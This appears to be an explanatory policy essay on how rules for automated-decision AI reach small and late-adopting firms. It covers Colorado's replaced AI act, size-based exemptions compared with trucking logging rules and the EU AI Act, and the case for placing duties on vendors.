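Colorado's first AI law never took effect. The state passed it in 2024, with duties for both developers and deployers of AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the state repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

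Firms will have little time to prepare. The state's attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, so the final version can't appear long before the law takes effect. The attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

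The Chamber's complaint is fair, although the businesses it represents would benefit from any delay. A small firm without a lawyer is unlikely to know what counts as egregious, while a company with a compliance department can start work from the draft.

Enforcement is also in some doubt. The AI company xAI sued over the original law in April, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. But the Chamber's comments and Zweifel-Keegan's article, both more recent, treat 1 January as the date to prepare for.

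| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| US logging devices | In force since December 2017 | None based on size; exempts trucks from before model year 2000 and drivers who seldom need a log |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforceable since July 2023 | None based on size |
| EU duties for most high-risk AI | Due on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 | Lower maximum fines and some simpler duties |
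| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Due on 1 January 2027 | The law it replaced excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Due on 1 January 2027 | Apply mainly to businesses with high revenue or a lot of personal data |

### Should small firms be exempt?

An exemption for small firms would make a deployer rule much easier to enforce. On Allen's figures, a rule that exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees would cut the number of American firms to watch by a factor of 20 and still cover 73% of workers. That looks like a good trade-off if the aim is, for example, to protect employees from unfair monitoring.

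Exempting small firms looks worse when they cause a disproportionate share of the harm. In trucking, large carriers already had few violations of the limits on driving hours, so a mandate that exempted small carriers would have achieved almost nothing. It is unknown whether small firms also use AI less safely. They have fewer experts to check a tool, but they also tend to make fewer decisions with it. A bad hiring tool at a firm of ten people, for example, can reject relatively few applicants.

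Exemptions based on size can also exempt the wrong firms. A three-person company that screens tenants for thousands of landlords can do more damage than a factory with 500 workers that uses AI to write its advertisements. The trucking rule exempted drivers according to how they worked, such as those who needed a log on no more than eight days in any 30. An AI rule could likewise exempt firms that make only a few important decisions a year with AI, whatever their size. But regulators can look up how many people a firm employs more easily than how many decisions it makes with AI.

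The EU mostly applies the law to small firms too, but lowers their maximum fines. A large company that breaks the rules for deployers of high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The 2026 changes also simplified some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

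Lower fines don't make compliance cheaper, though. If a small firm can't afford someone competent to oversee a system, it may stop using the system or, more likely, use it without telling anyone. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring less. Since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in their formal layoff notices whether AI was involved. Only larger employers making substantial cuts must file those notices, so the rule just adds a line to a document they already have to write. It also gives officials evidence about job losses that would be hard to collect through surveys.

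### Reaching late adopters through their vendors

Rules for the companies that sell AI tools avoid much of this difficulty, because few late adopters build their own systems. If 2,000 clinics buy a diagnostic tool from the same vendor, a regulator that makes the vendor fix a fault gets it fixed for all 2,000, including those that have never heard of the rule. The AI Act accordingly puts the heavier duties for high-risk systems on vendors, which must manage risks, check their data and design their products so that people can oversee them. Duties on the developers of the underlying models reach even more firms, but a model's developer seldom knows that a clinic is using it to read scans.

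Trucking's experience suggests two precautions. Someone other than the vendor has to test each product, or the official list will only give buyers false confidence. And when several products share faulty software, regulators need to trace the fault to its source instead of removing one brand at a time. Many AI tools are built on the same few models, so the same problem could easily arise with them.

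Withdrawing a product also puts the burden of replacing it on its users. After the November revocations, carriers that had bought a listed device in good faith had to replace it by a deadline. A hospital group could switch to another AI vendor in a few weeks, but a rural clinic might have nobody who knows how. It would therefore be better for regulators to test tools before late adopters buy them.

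Vendors also can't control everything their customers do. A hiring tool may pass its audit and still do harm if a manager doesn't look at the applications it rejects. Many late adopters will use a general chatbot instead of a specialised product. Under the AI Act, a firm that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on a vendor's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

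A dental practice that asks a chatbot to rank applicants for a receptionist's job could therefore face heavier duties than a multinational that buys an approved hiring tool. The rule makes sense for a software company that repackages a chatbot and sells it to recruiters. But it would also require technical documentation and a risk-management system from a dentist who may think of the chatbot as a search engine, and a regulator would probably never find out about the ranking.
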